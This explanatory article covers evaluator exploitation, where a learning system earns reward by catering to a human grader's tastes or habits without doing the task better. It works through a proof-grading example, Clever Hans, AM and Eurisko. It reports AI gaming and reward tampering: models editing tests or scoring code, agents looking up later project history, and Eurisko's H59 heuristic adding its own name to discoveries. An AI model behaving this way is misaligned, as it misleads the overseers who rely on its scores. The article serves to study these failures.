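# Learning systems that exploit a human evaluator's preferences instead of the task they are graded on

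## What does it mean to learn the evaluator instead of the task?

Evaluator exploitation is a machine learning failure in which a system rewarded by human evaluators earns more reward by catering to their habits and tastes, without doing better work. It can arise wherever human judgment determines the reward, such as when people rate a chatbot's answers, compare clips of a robot's movements or grade mathematical proofs. It is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designer wanted. It is hard to notice because designers usually measure a system's progress by the same reward the system has learned to earn.

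### A prover and the person who grades it

Suppose a program is being trained to write mathematical proofs. A person gives it a problem and approves or rejects the proof it submits. An approval counts as one point and a rejection as zero. After each batch of problems, a training procedure adjusts the program to make proofs like the approved ones more likely. The designer wants correct proofs, but the procedure rewards any proof the person approves, whether or not it is correct.

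Suppose the grader likes short, elegant proofs, as many mathematicians do. *Some Fundamental Theorems in Mathematics* (2018) notes that people often associate mathematical beauty with a short statement or a short proof, and *Reflecting on beauty* (2024) treats elegance as a quality of how someone proves a theorem rather than of what the theorem says. A proof with a gap can be as short and elegant as a sound one, and a grader who enjoys it may miss the gap.

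The same person also sets problems from easy to hard, as a textbook does. A problem's position in the session therefore hints at its difficulty and often its method. For example, the method that solved the sixth problem, with one step added, tends to solve the seventh. A prover that keeps a record of the session can learn to try the last method first. Its approvals rise, but they fall back as soon as somebody shuffles the problems.

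Both habits are evaluator regularities, which are stable patterns in an evaluator's judgments or choice of problems that are not part of the task. The evaluator is whoever supplies the reward, in this case the person. The task is what the designer wants done, in this case proving theorems correctly, whether or not the evaluator can recognise a correct proof.

A system's policy is the rule it learns in training for choosing its outputs. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) explains that a language model's policy is a probability distribution over the texts that could follow a prompt. The reward is a single number for how good an output was. Human grading is slow and expensive, so developers often collect human judgments, train a second model to predict them, and use this reward model for grading from then on. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means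 training a policy to score well with people or with a reward model fitted to their ratings. Developers usually start with a language model that can already follow questions, fit the reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, and then adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective". An evaluator can be a model as well as a person, since a reward model fitted to the grader's verdicts on proofs would tend to learn the grader's preference for short ones along with everything else that predicts approval.

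Ground truth is a measure of success at the task that does not depend on the evaluator's opinion. It is easy to get for a sum but harder for a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, where even a competent grader's verdict is still an opinion. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of AI systems on research-level proofs, several experts independently graded the answers to 18 questions on a scale from 0 to 3. Across 144 pairwise comparisons, their grades matched exactly 56.2% of the time and were within one point 89.6% of the time. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was right, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was faulty. Some of the disagreement came from graders who did not know that a theorem cited in the proof existed and applied. A grader's approval is decent evidence that a proof is correct, but graders can accept flawed proofs and reject correct ones.

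### Exploiting preferences and serving them

Evaluator exploitation is a gain in reward that comes through an evaluator regularity and brings no matching gain at the task. In an invented example, a grader approves 90% of short correct proofs, 40% of short faulty ones, 60% of long correct ones and 10% of long faulty ones. A prover that writes long proofs and gets half of them right wins approval 35% of the time. If it learns only to write shorter proofs, with half still right, its approval rate rises to 65%. If it instead keeps writing long proofs but learns enough mathematics to get 90% of them right, its approval rate rises only to 55%. Only the second change improves its task competence, meaning its performance at the task itself, and it keeps that improvement under any grader.

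*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a stricter, formal definition, under which reward hacking occurs only when training on an imperfect measure lowers true performance. The prover that only shortened its proofs would not count under that definition, since its proofs are no worse than before. The broader definition suits the subject better, because a designer who sees approval nearly double and believes that the mathematics has improved is mistaken even if nothing has got worse. In a well-known example from robotics, a simulated gripper appeared to grasp an object but had only placed itself between the object and the camera. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells this example in a collection of such cases.

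Tampering with the reward is different from learning the grader's tastes. A prover that found the file holding the approvals and filled it with ones would also collect unearned reward, but it wouldn't be exploiting those tastes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward gaming, which exploits a mistake in what the reward measures, from reward tampering, which interferes with the process that computes it. A more accurate reward model can in principle fix gaming, whereas tampering may call for better protection of the software, the hardware and the human feedback.

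Exploiting an evaluator is harder to distinguish from tampering with it when the evaluator is a person. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) counts influence over how a reward function learns or updates as feedback tampering. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) imagine a traffic system that could please its users by giving good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Both earn high reward, but they class the nudging as tampering because it changes the preferences that define success. By that standard, a prover that earns reward by appealing to the grader's existing taste is exploiting it, while a prover whose output gradually taught the grader to want only the proofs it could easily produce would be tampering.

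Exploiting faults in automatic tests is also often confused with learning the evaluator. When a program does the grading, there are no tastes to learn, only gaps in the code or the set-up. In late 2025 NIST, the US government's standards institute, gathered examples from evaluations of programming ability. AI models modified the tests or the scoring code, and some agents assigned to fix a bug looked up the later state of the software in the project's own history. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which a flaw in the simulated physics allowed. An engineer can often repair such a fault in an afternoon, but can't remove a human grader's preferences, such as a mathematician's fondness for brevity, in the same way.

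Some preferences are part of the task. A user who asks for an elegant proof should get one. *A New Style of Proof for Mathematics* (2018) lists beauty among the purposes of a proof and observes that some mathematicians will not accept a theorem until someone has found an elegant proof of it. Lambert similarly argues that a livelier or better organised answer from a language model is worth something to its reader, and that critics who dismiss this as "just style" miss part of what training on preferences delivers. If the prover's designer wants proofs that are both correct and elegant, a prover that learns the grader's liking for elegance is learning its task. The grader may behave identically whether or not the designer wants elegance, so the distinction depends on the designer's aims.

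Serving a grader and exploiting one are often hard to separate, because the features that graders overvalue usually have some value. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) makes this point about reward models, which wrongly favour features that are partly informative about quality. Similarly, a short proof is easier to check, and a rambling one sometimes means that its author got lost. Suppose a prover wins more approvals by replacing a page of argument with a citation of a known theorem. If the theorem exists and covers the case, the proof is as sound as before and easier to read, so the prover has served the grader. If the theorem doesn't exist, or needs an assumption that the problem doesn't grant, the prover has exploited the grader. Approval and proof length can't distinguish these cases, so someone has to check, without relying on this grader, whether the proofs stay correct as they get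 shorter. A designer who also asked for elegance may count the brevity as a gain, but it doesn't make up for an invalid proof.

### Clever Hans

The best-documented early case of evaluator exploitation is that of a horse named Hans. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, spent four years teaching him in a Berlin courtyard with primary-school equipment: wooden pins, a counting frame and charts of numbers. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot and got bread or carrots for correct answers. By 1904 he seemed able to add fractions, name dates, spell and pick the wrong note out of a chord. That September, thirteen men, including a circus manager, the director of the zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, watched him for two days. They reported finding no tricks and ruled out any familiar kind of unintended signal.

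That autumn Stumpf's colleague Oskar Pfungst began the experiments he describes in *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911). His main method was to vary whether the questioner knew the answer. For the sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that no one present knew the total. Pfungst alternated these trials with ordinary ones so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired or confused horse.

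| What Hans had to do | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Tap the number shown on a card | 98% right (42 trials) | 8% right (49 trials) |
| Find a named word in a row of cards | 14 of 14 right | 0 of 12 right |
| Add two numbers | 29 of 31 right | 3 of 31 right |

Hans could do none of these things alone, and Pfungst attributed the few successes to chance. Next he fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of 56 trials when he could see the questioner, but in 6% of 35 trials when he certainly could not. In those trials he strained at the lines to see the questioner.

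Pfungst then watched the people and found the signal. After asking a question, the questioner would lean forward slightly, and Hans would start to tap. At the expected number, the questioner relaxed and his head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Once Pfungst could make these movements on purpose, he could get any answer he liked without asking a question. In the laboratory he took the horse's role, tapping with his hand while each of 25 people concentrated on a number. All but two made the same movements, usually of less than a millimetre, and hardly any of them noticed they were moving.

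In the terms of the prover example, von Osten was the evaluator, carrots were the reward, arithmetic was the task, and the jerk of the head was the evaluator regularity. Hans's policy was to tap until the head went up. In Pfungst's reconstruction of the lessons, the pins, balls and spoken words kept changing, and the only constant was the teacher's movement at the moment when tapping had to stop. As Hans improved, von Osten grew less tense and his movements shrank until practised observers could not see them. Hans picked up his cue while he was answering, whereas a prover that hands in a finished proof has to rely on what it learned from past approvals.

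Honest and competent people had missed all this, for several reasons. The September commission set out to learn whether anyone was cheating, and nobody was. Its circus expert looked for the signals that trainers use. Observers were also impressed that Hans answered strangers while his master was away, which seemed to rule out a private code. But nearly everyone makes the movement, so each new questioner brought the same cue along. Replacing the person had little effect on the regularity; keeping the answer from the person removed it. (Tests that change the evaluator have to reckon with habits that evaluators share.)

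The horse's mistakes misled people too. He was often off by one and did worse with large numbers, as a struggling pupil would, but these errors came from the questioner, who relaxed a moment too early or could not concentrate for long enough. Von Osten blamed other failures on stubbornness. He also taught in a fixed order from easy to hard, and would not go on to five until he was sure Hans knew four. Pfungst remarks that if von Osten had once skipped ahead, he would have been amazed to find that the harder questions gave Hans no trouble. Hans was only watching the questioner's head, so advanced arithmetic was no harder for him than counting.

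Researchers who study animal minds still cite the case as a warning against overestimating an animal's mental abilities, as *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) does. In machine learning, the name's meaning has shifted. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) uses "Clever Hans effect" for models that rely on irrelevant cues in a dataset, such as image classifiers that detected COVID-19 equally well after researchers had covered the lungs in the chest X-rays. The horse's cue, by contrast, came from the person judging him.

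Hans learned to link a movement he saw with a movement he made, without intending to deceive anyone or needing to know what von Osten believed or wanted. Pfungst judged that link to be an "unintentional by-product" of a failed attempt at real education. Similarly, a procedure that makes approved proofs more likely will make short proofs more likely, even if nothing in the prover's policy represents the grader. More capable systems may also learn about the evaluator itself. Wang and colleagues argue that a language model can learn to represent its evaluator separately from the task, which would let it adapt to a new grader faster, but exploitation can begin without such a representation. NIST similarly counts a solution as cheating in an AI evaluation if it violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model's own intent may have been.

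## What did early theorem-proving and discovery programs learn from their users?

The early programs that worked on mathematics had no grader awarding points for approved proofs. People influenced them by choosing their starting knowledge and the order of their problems, redirecting them while they ran, and deciding afterwards which results deserved a name. The programs' developers reported no case of one earning credit by learning what its user liked, and most had no means of learning it. Observers still had to work out how much of the performance was due to the program rather than to people. One system, Eurisko, came close to the arrangement in the prover example, because its developer rewarded the parts of it that he liked.

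### The Logic Theorist and its stock of theorems

In 1957, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon reported on the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". It worked backwards from a statement, searching for axioms and earlier theorems that would yield it. They gave it the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, and it proved 38 of them. It could use earlier theorems in later proofs, and it failed to prove some theorems when it had fewer earlier ones in memory.

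Whitehead and Russell deserve part of the credit because they arranged the theorems so that later ones rest on earlier ones. But the program wasn't exploiting them, since nobody rewarded it and an earlier theorem is a legitimate thing to use in a proof. Shuffling the 52 theorems would have made its work harder, because it would have met some theorems before the ones they depend on. The prover in the example also does worse after a shuffle, but that is because it had been guessing the method from a problem's position in the session. Anyone who tests a prover by shuffling its problems therefore has to leave it the same stock of proved theorems. Otherwise its score could fall either because it lacks theorems it needs or because it can no longer guess from position.

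### How AM chose its work

*AM* (Lenat, 1976), a doctoral thesis at Stanford, describes a program with a less definite task. AM proposed new mathematical concepts and conjectures but did not prove anything. It began with 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as union and equality, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots for information such as its definition, its examples and its worth, a number for how valuable it was. AM worked only by filling in these slots, but filling one in could create a new concept with its own empty slots.

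There were soon hundreds or thousands of slots to choose from, so AM kept an agenda, a list of possible jobs in order of priority. When a heuristic proposed a job, it attached a reason and rated the reason from 0 to 1,000, using a small formula that Lenat had written by hand. A second formula combined the ratings of all the reasons for a job:

priority = min(1, √(R₁² + R₂² + …) / 1000) × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C)

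The Rs are the ratings of the reasons, A is the worth of the kind of action, F is the worth of the slot and C is the worth of the concept. Lenat's example is the job of checking the examples of prime numbers, with A at 100, F at 700, C at 800 and four reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500. The square root is about 648, so the multiplier is 0.648. The bracket is 630, so the priority is 408. AM took the job at the top of the list, worked on it for a time that depended on its priority, added any new jobs that came up and repeated the process. Lenat calls the formula an ad hoc guess. His experiments suggested that its exact form hardly mattered, and he concluded that AM's apparent intelligence lay in the reasons and their ratings.

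AM printed its top few jobs, and the user could interrupt to pick a different one or type a short command to raise or lower the interest of a concept. For example, raising the worth of primes from 800 to 1,000 would raise the priority of the job above from 408 to 473, which might move it ahead of other jobs and would also give it more computing time. AM followed these commands but had no procedure for inferring the user's preferences. Lenat had originally planned to give it a model of each user, but he never implemented it.

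Lenat himself adapted AM to its audience. He required it to have a reason for every job it ran, so that it would "appear 'smart' to the human user". The reasons were English sentences, kept partly for the user's benefit, and the program could only check whether two were identical. AM also tended to alternate between two theories, switching whenever the priority of one fell below that of the other. Most people found this "unpalatable", so Lenat added a reason called "focus of attention", which slightly raised the priority of any job on the same topic as the last few. He describes the original behaviour as non-human but not clearly wrong.

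That change may have improved the mathematics as well as suiting users' tastes. Lenat argues in *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on AM's successor, that promising fields often stall between bursts of discovery, and that a researcher who leaves at the first lull will make only superficial discoveries in many fields. The users who disliked the switching may therefore have been responding to a real fault. Either way, Lenat rather than the program learned what users liked, and he put it into the program by hand.

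### What AM found

AM got from sets to numbers in a few steps. One of its heuristics looked for tests that rarely came out true and proposed loosening them. In Lenat's illustration, AM tests 244 random pairs of lists for equality and finds only two equal pairs. The heuristic then proposes generalising list equality and rates its reason for doing so at 363, three times the ratio of failures to successes. One of the looser tests checks only whether two lists have the same length.

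An operation called CANONIZE then searched for a way to turn any two lists of the same length into identical lists. It found one, which was to replace every element with the symbol T. A list of three colours and a list of three cities both become T, T, T. The results were bags of Ts (a bag is a collection in which repeats count but order does not). Joining a bag of two Ts to a bag of three gives a bag of five, which is addition. From there AM went on to multiplication and to the operation that lists a number's divisors.

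Another heuristic led AM to the primes. The heuristic applied to any operation with more than 100 known inputs and more than 10 known outputs, and grouped the inputs that gave an extreme output. For the divisor operation, the extreme outputs were sets with zero, one, two or three members. AM created a concept for each group, including the numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes. It also conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, and that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture.

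By Lenat's count, AM defined about 200 new concepts. He judged about 130 of them acceptable, meaning that a human mathematician might have considered them, and about two dozen significant. He called the other sixty or seventy "real losers". He also counted two moments of insight and about twenty times as many moments of "stupid misdirection". Lenat, who had written the heuristics, made these judgments himself, without an independent panel.

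### How much of it was Lenat's?

User guidance during the runs seems to explain little of what AM discovered. Lenat states that every discovery in the thesis came from an unguided run, and that the best possible guidance could make AM two or three times faster, mostly through hindsight. When a user made AM treat sets as more interesting than numbers, it stayed with elementary facts about finite sets and never reached infinite ones. Both of AM's best discoveries began with concepts that Lenat thought dull. He disliked the time it spent on numbers with unusually many divisors, because he "knew" that primes were far more valuable, but those numbers turned out to be a good subject. AM would have dropped them if it had been following his taste during the runs.

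Lenat's influence on AM before the runs is harder to isolate. In a footnote, he argues that an idea should count as AM's own only if neither the author nor the user already knew it. He reasons that the author's heuristics "might unconsciously encode a path to that knowledge", and that the user might guide AM towards it without realising. Nearly everything AM found was already familiar. When Lenat removed the concept of equality, AM no longer found numbers. When he gave every concept the same initial worth, AM did noticeably worse but did not collapse. His initial ratings therefore helped, but his choice of starting concepts may have mattered more.

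In 1984 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a critique of AM alongside a defence. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program to illustrate what they saw as a general fault in their field: researchers built large, impressive-looking programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, which left others little to build on. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". Lenat's thesis partly supports this criticism. He wanted to record how much each heuristic contributed but could not easily do so, because he had combined many of them in large pieces of code. Without that record, nobody could tell which heuristics had produced the discoveries, or how closely the heuristics had been fitted to them.

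Lenat and Brown defended AM in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, tracing its success largely to the way it represented concepts. They also asked "where the meaning really resides" in the concepts such programs discover. Lenat had set out the main argument a year earlier. AM stored each concept as a short LISP program that tested whether something was an example of it. The test for a set of sets, for instance, checked that the object was a set and that every member was one too. If AM replaced "set" with "list", it got a test for a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. LISP has deep roots in mathematics, so small changes to short LISP programs often gave meaningful mathematics. AM was really searching a space of small LISP programs, and Lenat wrote that, seen this way, its success looked "much more like a fluke". As the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the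 same changes stopped producing useful concepts, and AM stopped making progress.

This explains AM's performance without hidden steering, but it concedes part of the criticism by attributing that performance to a fortunate choice of language rather than to any skill at discovery that AM could apply to a new subject. Lenat similarly conceded that AM's discovery of arithmetic had little significance, because AM already had the notion of a bag, which is the natural way to represent the inputs to arithmetic operations.

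Ken Haase, then at MIT, rebuilt much of AM to understand it. In *Discovery Systems* (1986), he found that multiplication was only one syntactic step from AM's starting point and the divisor operation only five, so an exhaustive search would eventually have reached both. He considered the intermediate concepts more important, which directed AM toward these operations and let people, particularly Lenat, connect its output with mathematics they knew.

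A second paper with the main title *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) examines AM's step to numbers. AM had produced a class called "BAGS-OF-Ts", which Lenat renamed "Numbers". The new name did not change what AM could compute, since bags of Ts add and multiply correctly under either name. Haase accepts that a complaint about the name alone might be merely philosophical, but he also found that AM had used its CANONIZE operation only once. The operation could recognise only a few simple ways in which lists differ, such as in the order or number of their elements, and its own output had no structure left for it to work on. AM therefore could not make the same kind of step again, as someone who understands numbers as a general abstraction can, for example by sorting whole numbers into odd and even. A reader who saw the word "Numbers" could easily credit AM with an understanding that was mostly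 the reader's own.

In a Usenet post, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich judged AM a success because its behaviour was interesting and novel, but a "methodological failure" because nobody had followed it up with studies of why it succeeded and failed. Haase's reconstruction, which goes some way towards such a study, suggests that much of AM's apparent competence came from its starting materials and from a generous reading of its output. Lenat's account suggests that little came from steering. None of this was evaluator exploitation in the strict sense, because AM received no reward for being read generously. As with Clever Hans, the audience credited the performer with a person's contribution, but AM, unlike Hans, was not picking up cues from anyone.

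### Eurisko and its author's approval

AM couldn't invent good heuristics for the new subjects it opened up, so Lenat designed Eurisko to do so. Eurisko handled heuristics like any other concept. Each had a worth from 0 to 1,000, and the program could create, change and delete them. A heuristic could therefore gain a high worth for reasons unrelated to how well it worked.

Lenat also gave Eurisko what he had left out of AM, a model of its user. Eurisko guessed a new user's profession and interests from small signs. For example, someone who wrote the square root of −1 as *j* was probably an engineer and would probably be comfortable with large equations. If the model indicated that a user liked conjectures, Eurisko could run the conjecture-making parts of its heuristics first. It kept the initiative with AI researchers, who enjoyed this, but with mathematicians it would "simulate being a quite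 subservient program". Lenat explained that he needed outside experts to test the system and add to its knowledge, and that a good first impression would keep them interested.

A system that models its users separately from its subject has one of the things it needs for more sophisticated exploitation, but there is little sign that Eurisko used its user models that way. Lenat wrote much of its knowledge about people by hand, and he reports that the program learned only simple models of new users. Those models mainly affected what it worked on and how it presented itself. A mathematician who found Eurisko pleasantly obedient might have overrated its mathematics, but Lenat doesn't report testing this.

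Lenat's role was closer to the prover example. Eurisko's best-known success was in a wargame called Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships within a fixed budget. Over 1,300 hours of computing time, Eurisko simulated battles between fleets, compared the winner with the loser and turned the differences into new design heuristics. After every 12 hours or so, Lenat went through the results, "weeding out heuristics he deemed invalid or undesirable, rewarding those he understood and liked". He credited about 60% of the final fleet to himself and 40% to Eurisko, and said that neither could have won alone.

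Lenat rewarded parts of the system according to his own judgment, and the heuristics he understood and liked were not necessarily the ones that won battles. A clear but mediocre heuristic could have gained worth over an effective one that he found baffling. Heuristics that tended to produce clear ones might then have gained worth too. Nobody looked for this effect, for instance by repeating the runs with another reviewer or with none, so the system may have exploited Lenat's taste, but no one has documented it.

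Eurisko had a measure of success that didn't depend on Lenat's taste, because a fleet either won its battles or lost them. Lenat started it off with twenty large, fairly fast ships, much like the fleets most other players brought. The fleet it entered in the 1981 national tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and without large weapons. Experienced players jeered at it, but it won. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a different fleet. Nobody connected with the program had played the game before the first tournament. A system that had only learned what people liked in a fleet would be very unlikely to have designed the 1981 one.

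Eurisko's wins depended on oddities in the rules. In the game, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so that 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 aboard and the ship fought on as before. Lenat called such finds loopholes rather than insights into naval warfare, and pointed out that the goal had been to win the tournament. They closely resemble the sliding robot that Krakovna and colleagues describe, because the weakness was in a set of rules and not in anyone's judgment.

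Eurisko's results in mathematics were less impressive. Lenat had worried that AM's heuristics might be disguised descriptions of known mathematics, and that they seemed sensible because existing mathematics had shaped people's intuitions. He strongly doubted it, and saw Eurisko's work in other fields as a good test. The tournament victories partly support him, since they show that the approach could work outside mathematics with a person's help. But in about 500 hours on set theory and number theory, Eurisko found no powerful new heuristics specific to either. It considered about a thousand new concepts and scored 200 of them as interesting, and the people who later inspected those 200 agreed. That agreement is weaker evidence than a tournament win, because people had also written the rules behind the scoring.

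One Eurisko heuristic, H59, received credit it hadn't earned. Soon after Eurisko created it, its worth rose almost to the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but could not see what it did so well. They watched it run and found that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. It was hard to stop heuristics from doing this because they had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard. Lenat eventually set aside a small part of the program that the rest could not alter.

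H59 was a case of reward tampering, since it altered an internal record and its success didn't depend on anyone's tastes. It was easier to catch than a heuristic that Lenat overrated for its clarity would have been, because anyone who watched H59 could see that it contributed nothing, while the overrated heuristic might have been partly useful.

### How the order of problems becomes information

A teacher usually arranges problems in an order that helps the learner. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of induction, based the design of a learning machine on this practice. The machine searches for a program that solves a given problem, trying likely and fast candidates first. If the machine assigns the solution probability *p* and testing it takes time *t*, the search takes roughly *t*/*p*. Solomonoff called this ratio the conceptual jump size. After each success, the machine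 updates its probabilities so that pieces of old solutions become more probable in new ones. Solomonoff used the term "training sequence" for a series of problems that keeps each jump small.

An invented example shows how much time this can save. Suppose a solution has six steps, each a choice among ten equally likely options. Testing all million candidates at a thousandth of a second each would take about 1,000 seconds. Suppose the teacher first sets a problem that needs only the first three steps. The machine solves it within a second and stores those steps as a single unit. If that unit is then as likely to be chosen as any one option was before, the full solution has a probability of one in 10,000, and the second search takes about ten seconds. The machine has learned something about the subject, so it would keep the benefit if another teacher took over.

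A machine can also learn about its teacher from the same sequence of problems. Suppose there are five methods, each taking a minute to try, and exactly one works on each problem. A machine that tries them in random order needs three minutes on average. If the previous method solves the teacher's next problem 80% of the time, and each of the others solves it 5% of the time, a machine that starts with the previous method needs a minute and a half on average. It has halved its time without learning which method suits which problem. If somebody instead sets problems at random, with all five methods equally likely to work, the average goes back to three minutes. Solomonoff's convergence theorem, which limits the total error of an ideal predictor, applies to a teacher's habits as much as to the mathematics.

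In the simplest version of Solomonoff's scheme, the machine can check its own answers, so the teacher's taste plays no part and the teacher can give away information only through the order of the problems. Taste matters when the teacher supplies the reward. From 2000, Marcus Hutter developed AIXI, an idealised agent that combines Solomonoff's method of prediction with the aim of maximising reward. If the reward is a person's approval, predicting that person can help the agent collect more of it. This follows from AIXI's design and hasn't been shown by experiment, since nobody can run AIXI in full. It isn't clear who first applied this idea to theorem proving, where a prover might learn its user's taste or habitual order of problems instead of mathematics.

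### Scores that stand in for taste

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from the early 2000s, can search for a proof without its reward depending on anyone's taste. The machine may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change will increase its expected reward. In a theorem-proving example, the reward is 1/*t*, where *t* is the time at which the machine produces the first verified proof. A proof at step 100 therefore earns twice as much as one at step 200, and an elegant proof earns no more than an ugly one produced at the same time. Because there is only one theorem, the machine also has no order of problems to learn. A person chooses the theorem and the rules for verifying a proof, but can't influence the reward once the search begins.

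Such a reward works only when the question is already fixed. A program that proposes its own concepts and conjectures needs a way to tell which are worth pursuing. A proof of correctness doesn't show this, since there are endless correct statements that nobody cares about. Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh surveyed five mathematical discovery programs, including AM, to see how they estimated interestingness. The programs checked whether a conjecture held in known examples, whether it was new, how surprising and complex it was, and how widely it or the concepts in it applied. Some also let the user set a goal that affected the scores.

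Each of these measures captures part of what mathematicians value, but a program can score well on one without producing anything worthwhile. For example, AM once combined two operations into a third that tested whether two things were equal and inserted the answer, true or false, into a set. Nobody had defined this operation before, so it would do well on novelty, but Lenat thought it "would clearly be better off left in that state". AM also gave high priority to combining concept after concept with the empty set, although the result was always the empty set. Lenat dealt with most such loops by adding a heuristic that treated very regular behaviour as a warning sign. This heuristic had to counteract the focus-of-attention reason, which kept AM on the same topic.

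AM treated two reasons as the same only if their wording matched exactly, so its priority formula could also count one reason twice. A job with a single reason rated 400 got a multiplier of 0.4. If a second heuristic proposed the same job for the same reason in different words, the multiplier rose to about 0.57, even though the job was no more promising than before.

In these cases the fault was in a formula that its author could read and change. Colton's own program, HR, combined several measures of interestingness in a weighted sum and let the user choose the weights. A user who liked simple concepts could give simplicity more weight, and anyone who inspected the settings could see that.

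## Why can't reward alone tell the learner which of the two to learn?

A human grader has no settings to inspect, unlike Colton's program HR, and the learner sees only the grader's verdicts. If we invent a grader with fixed habits, we can calculate what its verdicts reward.

### A grader in four numbers

Suppose the grader approves each kind of proof at the following rate.

| | Elegant | Plain |
|---|---|---|
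| Correct | 95% | 70% |
| Wrong | 60% | 5% |

Half of policy A's proofs are correct and half are elegant, independently of each other. Each of the four kinds of proof makes up a quarter of its output, so its approval rate is the average of the four figures, 57.5%. Policy B always writes elegantly but is right only 20% of the time, so its approval rate is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60%, or 67%. A procedure that makes approved proofs more likely will therefore favour B, even though B proves fewer than half as many theorems. A policy that was always elegant and never right would also beat A, with an approval rate of 60%.

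Correctness does count with this grader. If *c* is the share of proofs that are correct, *e* is the share that are elegant and the two are unrelated, the approval rate is

0.05 + 0.65*c* + 0.55*e* − 0.30*ce*

The highest possible approval rate is 95%, for a prover that is always both correct and elegant. The grader's taste therefore hasn't changed which policy is best, but it does affect which improvements raise approval soonest. Starting from policy A, making every proof elegant raises approval by 20 points, to 77.5%. To gain as much from correctness alone, the prover would have to go from 50% right to 90%. On hard theorems, the same amount of training usually can't improve correctness that much, so learning style raises approval faster.

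The last term in the formula makes the problem worse. Each extra percentage point of correct proofs adds 0.65 points of approval for a prover that never writes elegantly, but only 0.35 for one that always does. A prover that has already learned the grader's taste therefore gains about half as much approval from learning mathematics.

Very different provers can also earn the same reward. One that is always right and never elegant gets 70%, and so does one that is always elegant and right only two times in seven. A learner could estimate all four rates in the table instead of using only the average. It would find that correctness and elegance both raise approval, but it couldn't tell from the rates that correctness is the task and elegance is the grader's taste.

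### A habitual order

The problem can arise even if the grader never makes a mistake. Suppose a teacher asks whether each statement in a series of logic problems is provable and marks every answer accurately, but always alternates provable statements with unprovable ones. A learner that answers by position scores 100%, but would score about 50% if the statements were shuffled. A learner that works out the logic and is right 90% of the time does equally well in either order. As long as the statements alternate, training will favour answering by position over working out the logic.

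This would reverse if the teacher broke the pattern on one statement in five, because the position rule would then score 80% and the logician would still score 90%. The logician could still use position to guess on statements it can't settle, so the pattern would remain somewhat useful unless the order were random.

In both examples the reward depends on the task and the evaluator together. The average reward of a policy π is

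J(π) = Σₓ D(x) Σᵧ π(y | x) a(x, y)

D(x) is how often the evaluator sets problem x, where x includes the problem's place in the session. π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to problem x, and a(x, y) is the probability that the evaluator approves that answer. The evaluator determines both D and a, and the task matters only insofar as it affects the approvals.

If two policies have the same J, average reward gives no reason to choose one over the other. If they also give the same answers to every problem the evaluator sets, even a complete record of individual rewards can't distinguish them. The position rule and a perfect logician meet both conditions as long as the teacher alternates.

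### What an ideal learner would learn

A better learning algorithm would not remove this ambiguity. Solomonoff's ideal predictor considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. It gives a program of length L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so that each extra bit halves the weight, and averages the programs' predictions accordingly. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, presents Solomonoff's 1978 bound on the predictor's total error, which in simplified notation is

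Σₖ E[(ξₖ − μₖ)²] < ln 2 × K(μ) + constant

At step k, μₖ is the true probability of the next item and ξₖ is the predictor's estimate. E is an average over the sequences the true source could produce, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. The sum covers infinitely many steps but is finite, so the errors must shrink towards zero. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is less than about 693 plus the constant, which depends on the programming language.

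Hutter extends the bound to sequences that include a learner's actions and the rewards it gets for them. The source of such a sequence includes everything that determines the rewards, including the person who gives them, and the only condition on it is that some program can compute its probabilities. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, expects people to give the rewards eventually because "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong", and allows that they may be imperfect. If a grader's approvals depend partly on elegance, the predictor will converge on probabilities that also depend partly on elegance.

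Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe the relevant mathematics and another 200 to describe the grader's habits. The habits raise the bound by about 139. A predictor that understood the mathematics but ignored the habits might expect the grader to approve 30% of elegant but wrong proofs, when the grader actually approves 60%. Its squared error would be 0.09 per proof, so its total error on such proofs would exceed 139 after about 1,550 of them. Over a long enough run, a predictor would therefore make less error by learning the grader's habits than by ignoring them.

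Hutter points out that the guarantee covers only the history that occurs. In the alternating example, the position rule and a procedure that decides provability both fit every answer, so the data never change their relative weights. If the position rule takes 20 bits and the procedure takes 300, the position rule keeps 2²⁸⁰ times the weight. The predictor does very well on the session, but the theorem does not limit its errors in a shuffled session that never takes place.

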